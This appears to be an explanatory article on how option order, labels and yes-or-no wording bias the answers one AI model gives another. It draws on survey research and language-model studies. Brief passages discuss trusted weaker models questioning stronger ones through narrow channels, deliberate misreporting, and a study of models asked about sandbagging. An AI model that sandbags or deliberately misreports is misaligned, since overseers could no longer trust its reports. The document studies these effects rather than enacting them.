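# How question framing distorts what one AI model learns from another through fixed answer options

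## What happens when one model questions another through a fixed list of answers?

A closed question comes with a fixed list of permitted answers, such as yes and no or the letters A to D, while an open question lets the respondent compose a reply. Since at least the 1940s, pollsters have studied how the form of a closed question affects people's answers. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the same format to test what their models know. One model can also ask another closed questions. The questioner, typically the weaker of the two, writes a question and a list of options. The other model picks one, and the questioner acts on that answer, for instance by revising its own work or raising an alarm.

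The questioner is often a trusted model, meaning one that people judge unlikely to work against its operators, usually because it is weaker or better understood. The answering model has more knowledge, which is why it is consulted, but it can convey that knowledge only by picking an option from the list. Reordering the options or rewording the question can change its pick even though the facts stay the same. A framing effect is a systematic change of this kind, caused by a feature of the question that should not matter to its content.

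Suppose a company's nightly batch of payments fails. A small trusted model has to get it running again, and it asks a more capable model to pick the cause from three options: "database lock" (one program is holding records that another needs), "network fault" and "bad input". The more capable model has seen the logs and thinks the most likely cause is an expired certificate (the digital credential a server uses to prove its identity to another). That isn't on the list, so it picks "network fault", perhaps because an expired certificate also makes connections fail. The small model then starts testing the network.

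In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) built such an arrangement from two Anthropic models. Claude Haiku, the smaller one, attempts a problem in mathematics, science or programming, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether its approach to step 3 is correct. Claude Opus, the larger one, answers them, and Haiku revises its attempt. Haiku corrected some of its errors this way, though on the easier problems it did about as well when it answered its own questions. The transcripts also include a failure similar to the certificate problem. On one algebra problem, Haiku asked about each step of its factorisation and Opus confirmed them all, but the error was in the set-up, which none of the questions covered.

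### Why restrict the answers at all?

The most obvious reason to use fixed answer options is that they save time and work. A program can score a letter instantly, whereas a written answer takes time to generate and is harder to grade. *EQUATOR* (2025) cites a case in which one model took 7 hours to answer a set of school mathematics problems in open form and 13 minutes to answer a version with four options. Fixed options also make answers comparable, because every model chooses from the same list.

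Another advantage of a fixed list is that it limits how much information an answer can carry. A bit is the information in an answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A pick from K options can tell apart at most K cases, so it carries at most log2 K bits, which is one bit for yes or no and two bits for four options. It carries that maximum only if the options were equally likely from the questioner's point of view. If the questioner was already 80% confident of a "yes", the answer carries about 0.72 bits on average. Opus's answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged 1,083 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the ceiling of about 16.6 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues use, an answer of that length carries at most about 18,000 bits.

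A narrow channel can be useful for security. Rinberg and colleagues sketch a design in which the most capable model sends out only yes-or-no answers, and a smaller gateway model turns them into full text for the user. Because so little data gets out, a thief would struggle to steal the large model's weights, the numbers that make it up. An answering model that can only pick an option also can't talk the questioner into anything, but the same limit keeps it from mentioning the certificate.

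The cap limits only how many bits an answer can carry, whatever those bits are about. If the answering model tends to pick whichever option comes first, its choice partly reflects the order of the list, which the questioner wrote and already knows.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, write that closed questions have the main advantages of standardisation and economy, and the main drawbacks that the options may not suit the respondents and may influence what they choose. In an experiment they review, Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. When people chose from a card listing five values, all but 1% of the answers fell into those five. When others answered in their own words, nearly 60% of the answers fell outside them. A researcher who saw only the closed results could not have known that the list was poor. Balepur,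 Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, similarly argue that multiple-choice tests of language models fit poorly with how people use the models and do not fully test what the models know.

### How people get from a question to an option

Psychologists who study surveys divide answering into four steps. In the version in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988), a respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and selects a response. To select a response, the respondent maps the judgment onto one of the options, and may also edit the answer to agree with earlier ones or to sound acceptable.

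A human engineer asked the payment question would work out what sort of failure the questioner means, recall the logs, conclude that the certificate has expired, and then look for the closest option. Only the last step, mapping the answer to an option, fails here. But because the steps overlap, the options can also interfere with earlier ones. Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, describe a 1986 study in which many people picked the invention of the computer as an important social change when it was on the list, while few mentioned it when the question was open. The list had changed what people thought the question was about. An engineer who reads three options about databases, networks and data might likewise never think of certificates. Retrieval is also incomplete because people recall what is most accessible at that moment. As Tourangeau and Rasinski point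 out, even someone with a stable attitude can therefore answer unreliably.

The four-step account barely covers effort. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged it still productive but thought it needed supplements covering motivation and the social side of an interview. One such supplement is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, looked for it in a 1980 American survey that asked several hundred people to rate how important 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, are in a child. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with less education varied their ratings less, as the theory predicts. Parents, who ought to care more about the subject, did not vary their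 ratings more than anyone else, which the theory does not predict. The measure is crude, since some people may really think all 13 qualities are equally important. Krosnick and Alwin also list other habits that satisficing might explain, such as picking the first or last option and agreeing with whatever the question proposes.

### How much of this applies to a language model?

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the software takes the most probable token. When the answer options are labeled with letters, the choice therefore depends on the probabilities of those few letters.

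The last two steps of the survey account, judging and mapping, have a plausible counterpart in this process. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, on four-option science questions. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found that a probe could identify the winning option as soon as the model had read the last one. When they shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, the probe could still identify the winning text at that point, but not its letter. The letter became readable only just before the model produced its answer. So the models seem to choose an option by its content first and find its label afterwards.

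However, editing the early signal hardly changed the output. Edits had a clear effect only at the last token before the answer, so the early signal does not set the letter directly. Other work on model internals fits the two-stage picture reasonably well. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traced answer selection to one to three middle layers of a model and found that later layers raise the probability of the chosen symbol. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) distinguished components that mainly read the content of the options from components that match the letters.

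Interpretation and retrieval are harder to identify separately. One of Wong and colleagues' tasks states the answer in the prompt ("This object is white. What color is this object?"), so the model doesn't need to recall anything. Their models also answered without writing out any reasoning, and larger models that reason first may work differently.

Satisficing carries over less well. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) applies the theory to language models on the ground that they too can give adequate-looking answers without deep engagement. As a description of the output that seems fair. As an explanation it is doubtful, because people satisfice to save effort, and a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. It does not get bored near the end of the questionnaire. (A model that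 reasons before answering can reason for longer or shorter, so for such models the comparison has more to it.)

An interviewer hears when a person gives an answer that is not on the card, but software that scores a model often looks only at the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescales them to add up to one. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) documented the resulting error in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter from A to D, so it was about to answer the quoted question rather than make a forecast. The five permitted numbers together typically had a probability of around one in a quadrillion, but the scorer rescaled them into a normal-looking forecast. Averaged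 over three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted readers' success no better than chance.

The method used to get a model's answer can affect how consistent that answer is when the options are reordered or relabelled. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) had ten models play survey respondents, compared eight ways of getting a closed answer from them, and varied the order and labelling of the options. For the larger models, agreement across those variations was 0.27 when the answer was read from the probabilities of the first token and 0.74 when the model had to write out one valid option, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

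### Four ways an answer can mislead

In the payment batch, the answering model picked "network fault", but the cause was the certificate. The pick alone does not show why the model was wrong.

A difference between two answers may be due to chance, because models sample their answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that hosted models can vary even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the company ran one large model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions, then got 1,000 identical ones after changing the low-level code. Short answers vary less, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), because they have fewer tokens that can fluctuate. A one-letter answer at temperature zero should usually stay the same unless two options are nearly tied.

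Repeating a question does not average out a framing effect. If the answering model favours whichever option comes first, its answers will still lean towards that option after a thousand repetitions.

The answering model may also be wrong out of ignorance. Perhaps the logs never mentioned a certificate and the model did consider a network fault most likely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates honesty from truthfulness for such cases, since a model with false beliefs can report them honestly and still say something false. A model that deliberately misreports has correct beliefs but picks an answer that doesn't match them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth.

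*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. A fixed list makes this harder. When the list omits the certificate, no option states the answering model's view, so "network fault" could be a false statement about the cause or an honest answer to "which of these three is closest?".

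When a model answers a yes-or-no question about itself, it can be hard to tell why it gave that answer. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 questions about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), and the correct answer was always no. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes to 3 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to 6. These errors are not necessarily lies, because a model may have little information about its own training or may tend to answer yes. Three other models answered all 11 correctly, but a model that always answers no would get the same score.

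### The split-ballot experiment

Survey researchers detect framing effects with split-ballot experiments, in which they give random halves of a sample different versions of a question and compare the answers. Because the halves are random, a difference in answers larger than sampling error must come from the question.

The differences can be large even for plain facts. Kalton and Schuman describe a comparison of several ways to ask about family income by telephone. One version asked whether income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until the person said no. Another started at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. The share of people reporting $15,000 or more was 37.5% in the ascending version and 63.7% in the descending one. We would expect this pattern if some people gave whichever answer ended the questions soonest, but the figures can't prove that they did.

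The experiment is easier to run on a language model than on people. A person who has answered one version remembers it, but a model can receive each version in a separate conversation, so its answers to the same question can be compared directly. For the payment batch, an experimenter would ask many times with "database lock" listed first and many times with "bad input" first, then check whether the picks differ more between the two orders than between repeats of the same order. Without those repeats, random variation could be mistaken for a framing effect.

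The method tests consistency. Kalton and Schuman warn that it usually cannot identify which version of a question is best, and that agreement between versions does not make the answers right. For example, the answering model might pick "network fault" under all six orders of the three options even though the actual cause is an expired certificate.

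## Does the order of the options change the answer?

The small model has to list "database lock", "network fault" and "bad input" in some order, and the answering model may favour one of them because of its position in the list. Survey researchers have found two such position effects in people, primacy (favouring early options) and recency (favouring late ones).

### Lists that people read and lists that they hear

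The 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included a split-ballot experiment on this. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities of children and asked which three were the most desirable. Two thirds of the sample saw the standard list and one third saw it reversed. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, another paper from 1987, Krosnick and Alwin compared the two groups, 1,351 people in all. Some of the shares of people who put a quality among their top three were:

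| Quality | Standard list | Reversed list |
|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 26.4% (1st on the card) | 10.1% (13th) |
| Honesty | 65.7% (3rd) | 48.4% (11th) |
| Sound judgment | 38.6% (5th) | 40.8% (9th) |
| Consideration for others | 24.9% (11th) | 39.5% (3rd) |
| Being a good student | 6.5% (13th) | 16.4% (1st) |

Good manners dropped from fifth most popular to eleventh when it moved to the bottom of the card. Honesty lost 17 points but still ranked first in both versions. The people who saw the standard list were better educated, so the assignment was not quite random, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was. When interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, the order hardly mattered, perhaps because people already knew the list and had taken three items off it.

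The effect was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. The three qualities at each end of the list all shifted significantly among people with at most a high-school education and a low vocabulary score, but only one of the six did among those with some college and a high score. Satisficing predicts this difference, since finding the best three of 13 takes the first group more effort, although unequal sample sizes account for part of it.

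The order of the options changed how popular individual qualities were much more than it changed the pattern across answers. Earlier research had found one contrast running through all 13 qualities, between valuing self-direction (judgment, curiosity) and valuing conformity (obedience, good manners). Krosnick and Alwin fitted a statistical model to both groups and found the same contrast, with each quality related to it in the same way. An early place on the card only added variation unrelated to the contrast. One exception was conformity's correlation with income, which was −0.27 in one group and −0.46 in the other, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Finding the contrast also took 13 judgments from each of several hundred people, far more data than a questioner has when it acts on one pick.

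When interviewers read the options aloud, respondents tend to favor the last one instead. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, pooled 548 split-ballot experiments from Gallup telephone surveys on the order of two options. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points by coming last. Significant recency effects appeared in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy effects in 1.8%, few enough to be due to chance. The other 79% or so showed no significant effect.

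The average recency effect was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 among people with at least some college. Questions that were harder to understand, judged by sentence and word length, produced a larger effect, but only among people without college. The effect was also larger when the options were whole sentences and when the question came late in a long interview, but it did not vary with age.

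The usual explanation for the reversal is that the options people think about most depend on how the list is presented. On a printed card, the early options set the standard for judging the later ones, and people tend to look for reasons in favour of whatever they are considering. By the time they reach the bottom, they have too much in mind to give the last options as much thought, and those willing to take the first acceptable answer may already have chosen. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, the second option interrupts any thought about the first. People have time to think about the last option because no other follows it, and they also remember it best.

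Holbrook and colleagues found some support for this in how questions are phrased. People who hear "Which of the following" know to wait for the whole list. A question such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after its first sentence, so people may form an answer before they hear any options. Recency was about 1.5 points weaker for questions of this second kind. In recordings of 71 interviews, interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after such an opening sentence and 0.32 seconds between the options of a question without one. The difference in pauses is marginal and rests on one question of each type.

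We can't predict from this whether a language model will favor earlier or later options. It reads the whole list as text, without an interviewer's pauses, and can still draw on the first option as well as the last when it answers.

### Position or label?

In a lettered list, the first option is also option A, so a model that keeps picking it may be responding to its position or to its letter. A label effect is a tendency to choose a particular answer symbol or word regardless of what it stands for.

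In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave every correct answer in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, the same letter and position. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. An instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% with A and 69.1% with D.

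To find out whether the letters or the positions were responsible, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. GPT-3.5-turbo still favoured much the same letters. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, most of the imbalance disappeared. They concluded that the letters were the main cause and that the effect of position varied irregularly with the model and the task. In Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, for instance, a marked imbalance remained without letters. Removing the letters also changes how the model gives its answer, so the test doesn't completely isolate their effect.

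Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, reached a similar view using questions with no correct answer. They asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, such as a person's sex or health insurance status. All the models showed a substantial bias toward "A". In a follow-up on some of the models, they randomised letters and positions independently and found that label effects were more common than position effects. They suspected that "A" benefits from often being the first word in English sentences. So they replaced the label "B" with "I", which starts sentences even more often, and the small models switched to favouring "I". When they used less distinctive letters, such as R, S and N, label effects weakened somewhat but position effects grew.

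Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found the same trade-off in the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They showed it three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. They drew the sets at random, so each candidate should have been picked about half the time, and they varied the order and the labels independently. GPT-4 picked the candidate listed first 63% of the time and picked B over C 74% of the time. It picked the first candidate 54% of the time when the labels were letters, but 73% of the time when they were the symbols % and *. A questioner that drops the letters to avoid a label effect may therefore get a stronger position effect.

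GPT-4 picked B 69% of the time even when the question was which set was farther away, which suggests that B doesn't win just because it is next to A in the alphabet and so seems "closer". The two effects were worst together. With the sets in the order A, B, C and the question asking which was closer, GPT-4 picked B, the first candidate, 92% of the time.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

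Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-4 favored the first option (primacy), while Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found that all nine models they tested favored the last (recency). They asked each model 62 questions from the World Values Survey, in the original form and with ten kinds of changes, and repeated every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. When they reversed the answer scale, so that the first option became the last, the models chose that option more often, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often.

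Labels may explain part of the conflict. Reversing the scale left the numbers in place, so "1: Very important" became "1: Not important". A bias toward high numbers would therefore produce the same result as a bias toward the end of the list. Rupprecht and colleagues' design can't separate the two biases, but Brucks and Toubia's can. The tasks also differ, since a rating scale has a natural order, unlike two random sets of countries.

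Better designs may not reveal one common direction, because the lean can change even within a single model.

In Brucks and Toubia's main experiment, Llama 3.1 chose the first candidate 58% of the time. When they added a sentence saying they had chosen or randomised the order and labels, it favoured the second. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-30B avoided option C at first but favoured it once the prompt contained five worked examples. They also found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data. A questioner therefore can't measure this bias once and assume it will hold for the next prompt.

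The direction of the effect is easier to predict when the options come before the background text. Most language models use causal attention, which means each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes those options without the text. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69% with the passage before the options and 55% with the passage after them. The drop was 22 points when the correct option was A but only 10 when it was D, the option nearest the passage. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no gap. In the payment example, the small model should put the logs before the three options.

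### Two ways to measure the effect

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes when the options are reordered. Zheng and colleagues used a measure based on recall. Recall at a position is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the correct option is in that position. A model that doesn't favor any position or letter should have about the same recall at every position, so the standard deviation of recall across positions measures the unevenness. With ordinary lettering, recall by position and recall by letter are the same. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters.

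The two measures can disagree. Suppose that two invented models each answer four two-option questions in both orders:

| | Right when the correct option is first | Right when the correct option is second | Flip rate | Standard deviation of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | Questions 1 and 2 | Questions 3 and 4 | 100% | 0 points |
| Model Y | All four | Questions 1 and 2 | 50% | 25 points |

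Model X always picks the first option on questions 1 and 2 and the second option on questions 3 and 4. Its recall is 50% at both positions, which looks balanced, but every answer depends on the order. Model Y knows the answers to questions 1 and 2 and always picks the first option on the other two. Its recall is 100% at the first position and 50% at the second. Model X is the worse adviser for a questioner that asks once and acts on the answer, which shows up in the flip rate (100% for model X, 50% for model Y) but not in the recall gap between positions.

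When every question is asked in both orders, a large gap in recall between option positions means that many answers changed with the order. If each question is asked in only one order, the gap may instead arise because the questions whose correct answer comes first are easier.

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, report a case in which the measures differ. They tested Laya, a small model that scores all the options at once instead of generating text, on 951 questions. Reordering the options changed its answer on 25.8% of them, but its accuracy differed by only 10.1 points between questions with the correct option first and those with it last. Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because trying more orders gives a model more chances to flip, and random sampling can also change its answers.

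### The order matters most when the model is undecided

Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of an answer as the model's belief about the content multiplied by its prior preference for the label or position, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For two options, it is convenient to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first option's probability to the second's. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, and log-odds of x give the first option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

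Suppose the content alone gives the correct one of two options log-odds of 0.4, or a 60% chance of being picked, and the first slot adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever option is in it. With the correct option first, its log-odds are 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the model picks it 77% of the time. With the correct option second, the wrong option gets the 0.8, so the correct option's log-odds are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the model picks it only 40% of the time.

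With a support of 3, the same slot effect matters much less. The log-odds are 3.8 or 2.2, depending on the order, so the model picks the correct option 98% or 90% of the time. If the model always gives its most probable answer, reordering flips its answer to the first question but not the second. Under these simple assumptions, an answer flips whenever the support for it is smaller than the slot effect. On the same scale, the average recency effect in the Gallup experiments would correspond to a slot effect of about 0.04 on an evenly divided question.

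Khan and L's results fit this pattern. When they sorted Laya's answers by confidence, the flip rate was 54% in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. The pattern may also help explain the strong label effects in the census questions, since a model has little reason to prefer any answer about the sex of an unspecified person. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders, the answers of models without instruction tuning were close to evenly split.

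The slot effect is constant in the simple model, but Brucks and Toubia found that it can change with the labels and the wording. The simple model is still useful for identifying when the order of the options could change the answer. In the payment example, if none of the three listed causes fits the logs well, a small pull toward the first option may be enough to decide the answer.

### Does reasoning first remove the effect?

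A model that reasons before it answers might find better support for one option and so depend less on the order, but the evidence is mixed. In Brucks and Toubia's experiment, asking GPT-4 to explain its answer reduced how often it picked the first candidate from 68% to 58%, but asking GPT-3 to explain made it pick the first candidate more often. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' performance varied less than other models' with the position of the relevant document among several, though that is a different task from choosing among options.

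*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters explain their reasoning before making economic choices. The estimated position effect grew in three of them. In Llama 3.1, for example, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In Qwen 3 it changed direction and became larger, going from 0.31 to −1.14.

The type of question seems to matter as well. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models acting as judges favoured the last option, but were much more resistant to this bias on factual questions than on questions of human preference. We would expect this from the log-odds example if one option has strong support on factual questions but not on questions of taste.

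*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) tested 13 combinations of models and prompts on multiple-choice questions. The models included DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In 12 of the combinations, position effects were stronger on questions where the model reasoned for longer, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy.

Such a correlation alone does not show that long reasoning causes the effect. Models may reason for longer when they are undecided, which is also when order matters most. Controlling for accuracy only partly solves this problem, because a model can answer two questions correctly and still be much less sure of one. The researchers also cut reasoning short and observed what happened to the answers, which NeuronFeed's *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias* describes as causal evidence. Under either explanation, if a model reasons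 for unusually long before picking, the questioner has reason to ask again with the options in a different order.

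## Does the wording of a yes-or-no question change the answer?

The small model could drop its list and ask a yes-or-no question, "Is the network at fault?" It could also ask the reverse, "Is the network working properly?" These questions differ in polarity, meaning that one asks whether a claim is true and the other asks whether its opposite is true. A consistent answering model should say yes to one and no to the other, but neither people nor language models do so reliably.

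### Forbidding, allowing and agreeing

In 1941 Donald Rugg, an American survey researcher, published a split-ballot experiment on free speech. When interviewers asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% of people said no. When they asked a comparable sample whether it should forbid such speeches, 46% said yes. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found a gap in the same direction. A common explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Some people may therefore answer no to both questions, which could be consistent if they think the government should discourage the speeches without banning them.

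Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which some people heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, while others heard the reverse. The share agreeing with the first statement should equal the share disagreeing with the second, but 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame and 43.2% disagreed that social conditions were.

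Experiments that added a token alternative, changing "Do you favour X?" to "Do you favour or oppose X?", generally found only small differences in people's answers. Spelling out a real alternative often made a large difference, though it may also have given people something new to consider.

### Do models agree too much as well?

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, rewrote American opinion-poll questions in ways known to change people's answers, and gave both versions to nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. They tested five human biases, including acquiescence and the tendency to answer differently when asked about "forbidding" something rather than "not allowing" it. No model matched the human pattern on all five. All of them also changed their answers when the questions contained typing errors or scrambled letters, which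 people tend to ignore. Unlike people, the models were not more easily swayed when they were uncertain.

But their test of acquiescence had a weakness. It replaced a choice between "more united" and "more divided" with a question beginning "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". Braun (2025) objects in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that it isn't always clear what a yes or a no to such a negative question means.

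Braun gave five models questions about legal texts in several forms. One form offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. Others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, switching from two options to the plain yes-or-no question raised the number of rejecting answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concluded that the models were biased toward the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

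Whether the models seem to favor "yes" or "no" depends on which answers one compares. The two-option question always named the accepting answer first, which could have made that answer too popular and the yes-or-no versions seem to favor "no" by comparison. Comparing "Do you agree?" with "Do you disagree?" avoids this problem. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of them, so half of its answers to the pair should be yes. In Braun's English counts, "yes" made up 60% to 65% of the answers for four of the models and 49% for GPT-4o. By this measure, most of them leaned toward "yes", or perhaps toward the first option, since the example prompts all print "Yes" before "No".

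In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) used questions with known correct answers. For example, they told a model that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. They gave 14,320 such prompts to 29 models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low where possible. They measured bias as a model's accuracy when the correct answer was yes minus its accuracy when the correct answer was no. A model that always says yes scores +1, and one that always says no scores −1.

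Fifteen models leaned toward yes and fourteen toward no, though a few had scores close to zero. Even models from the same family leaned in different directions. Qwen3 scored +0.84 in its smallest version, −0.57 at 4 billion parameters, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Only nine of the 29 models got more than half of the questions right both when the correct answer was yes and when it was no.

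The form of a negation mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that he will probably come?" can be a request for agreement, in which case "yes" means that he probably will. Sonnet said yes to 84.5% of the "not correct" and "not valid" questions, so it may have read them that way, in which case the scoring counted reasonable answers as wrong. A questioner should avoid the ambiguity, whichever reading is better.

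### What can a "yes" mean?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas, wording each question in opposite directions. The models too often gave the same answer to both wordings, and the wording swayed them far more than it sways people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were also sensitive to label changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

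Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reused Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas to find the source of the inconsistency. The twenty dilemmas cover subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution, and each offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, where each configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. The experiment used 1.35 million separate requests.

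Suppose a model answers yes to both "Do you approve of breaking the rule? Answer yes or no." and "Do you oppose breaking the rule? Answer yes or no." The answers are inconsistent, but these two questions alone can't show why. The model may tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, prefer the word "yes" or pick whichever option is printed first.

Huang's remedy was to ask the question with every combination of the features, which experimenters call crossing them. Changing "approve" to "oppose" and printing either "yes" or "no" first gives four versions. These separate the effect of position from the effect of the answer word, but "yes" still always accepts what the question proposes. Huang therefore also asked for letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". Varying "approve" or "oppose", which letter means yes, and the printed order gives eight versions. Averaging over all eight cancels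 out a preference for the letter A or for the first option, but not a tendency to accept whatever the question proposes. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment, and it resembles acquiescence in people.

### Separating the opinion from the pull

The basic calculation uses two versions of a question that differ in one feature. Let p+ be the probability that a model favours breaking the rule when "yes" is the answer that says so, and p− the probability when "no" is. Then

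z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

Here z estimates the model's stance and b the pull toward "yes". Both run from −1 to +1.

Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 80% of the time and no to "Do you oppose?" 40% of the time. Both answers favour breaking the rule, so p+ = 0.8 and p− = 0.4. That gives z = 0.2, a slight lean toward breaking the rule, and b = 0.4, a strong tendency to answer "yes". A consistent model with the same stance would favour breaking the rule 60% of the time under both wordings, giving z = 0.2 and b = 0.

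Huang separated the effects of word and position on b by measuring it once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two results is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 with "yes" first, so it answered "no" to almost everything. Of that score, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position, so the model favored "no" and also favored whichever option came last. These figures imply a score of about −0.48 with "no" printed first, where the two effects oppose each other.

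The main results for five configurations are below. Positive numbers are pulls toward "yes", the first option or accepting the proposal. The apparent pull is the result of a simple comparison of the two polarities with "yes" printed first.

| Configuration | Apparent pull | Word | Position | Accepting the proposal (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
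| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 appears to reject every proposal when the options are "yes" and "no", but with letters it showed no clear tendency to reject or accept. Its yes-or-no figures are less reliable than the others because Huang's software could read all the answers in only 43% of the planned sets of four versions. Comparing "approve" with "oppose" would suggest that Luna's answers were nearly free of bias, but with letters it tended to accept both proposals. This tendency also appeared with other labels, such as numerals and plus and minus signs, and at every reasoning setting.

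Oddly, Luna's tendency to accept proposals does not show up in its yes-or-no answers, even though saying "yes" also accepts the proposal. Either an equally strong preference for the word "no" cancels it out, or the tendency depends on the answer format.

A further experiment supports the second explanation. The main design changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". Huang also rewrote the whole question, so that one version asked about one course of action and the other asked about the alternative. Luna's +0.42 then fell to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, while its word figure went from −0.03 to −0.29. For Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, rewriting made the pull toward "no" stronger. The pulls therefore depend on how the question is reversed as well as on the model.

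### Is the model robust, or just decided?

A small b may mean that the wording hardly affects a model. It may also mean that the model strongly favored one answer to each question, since a bias toward a word, like the slot effect, makes little difference in that case.

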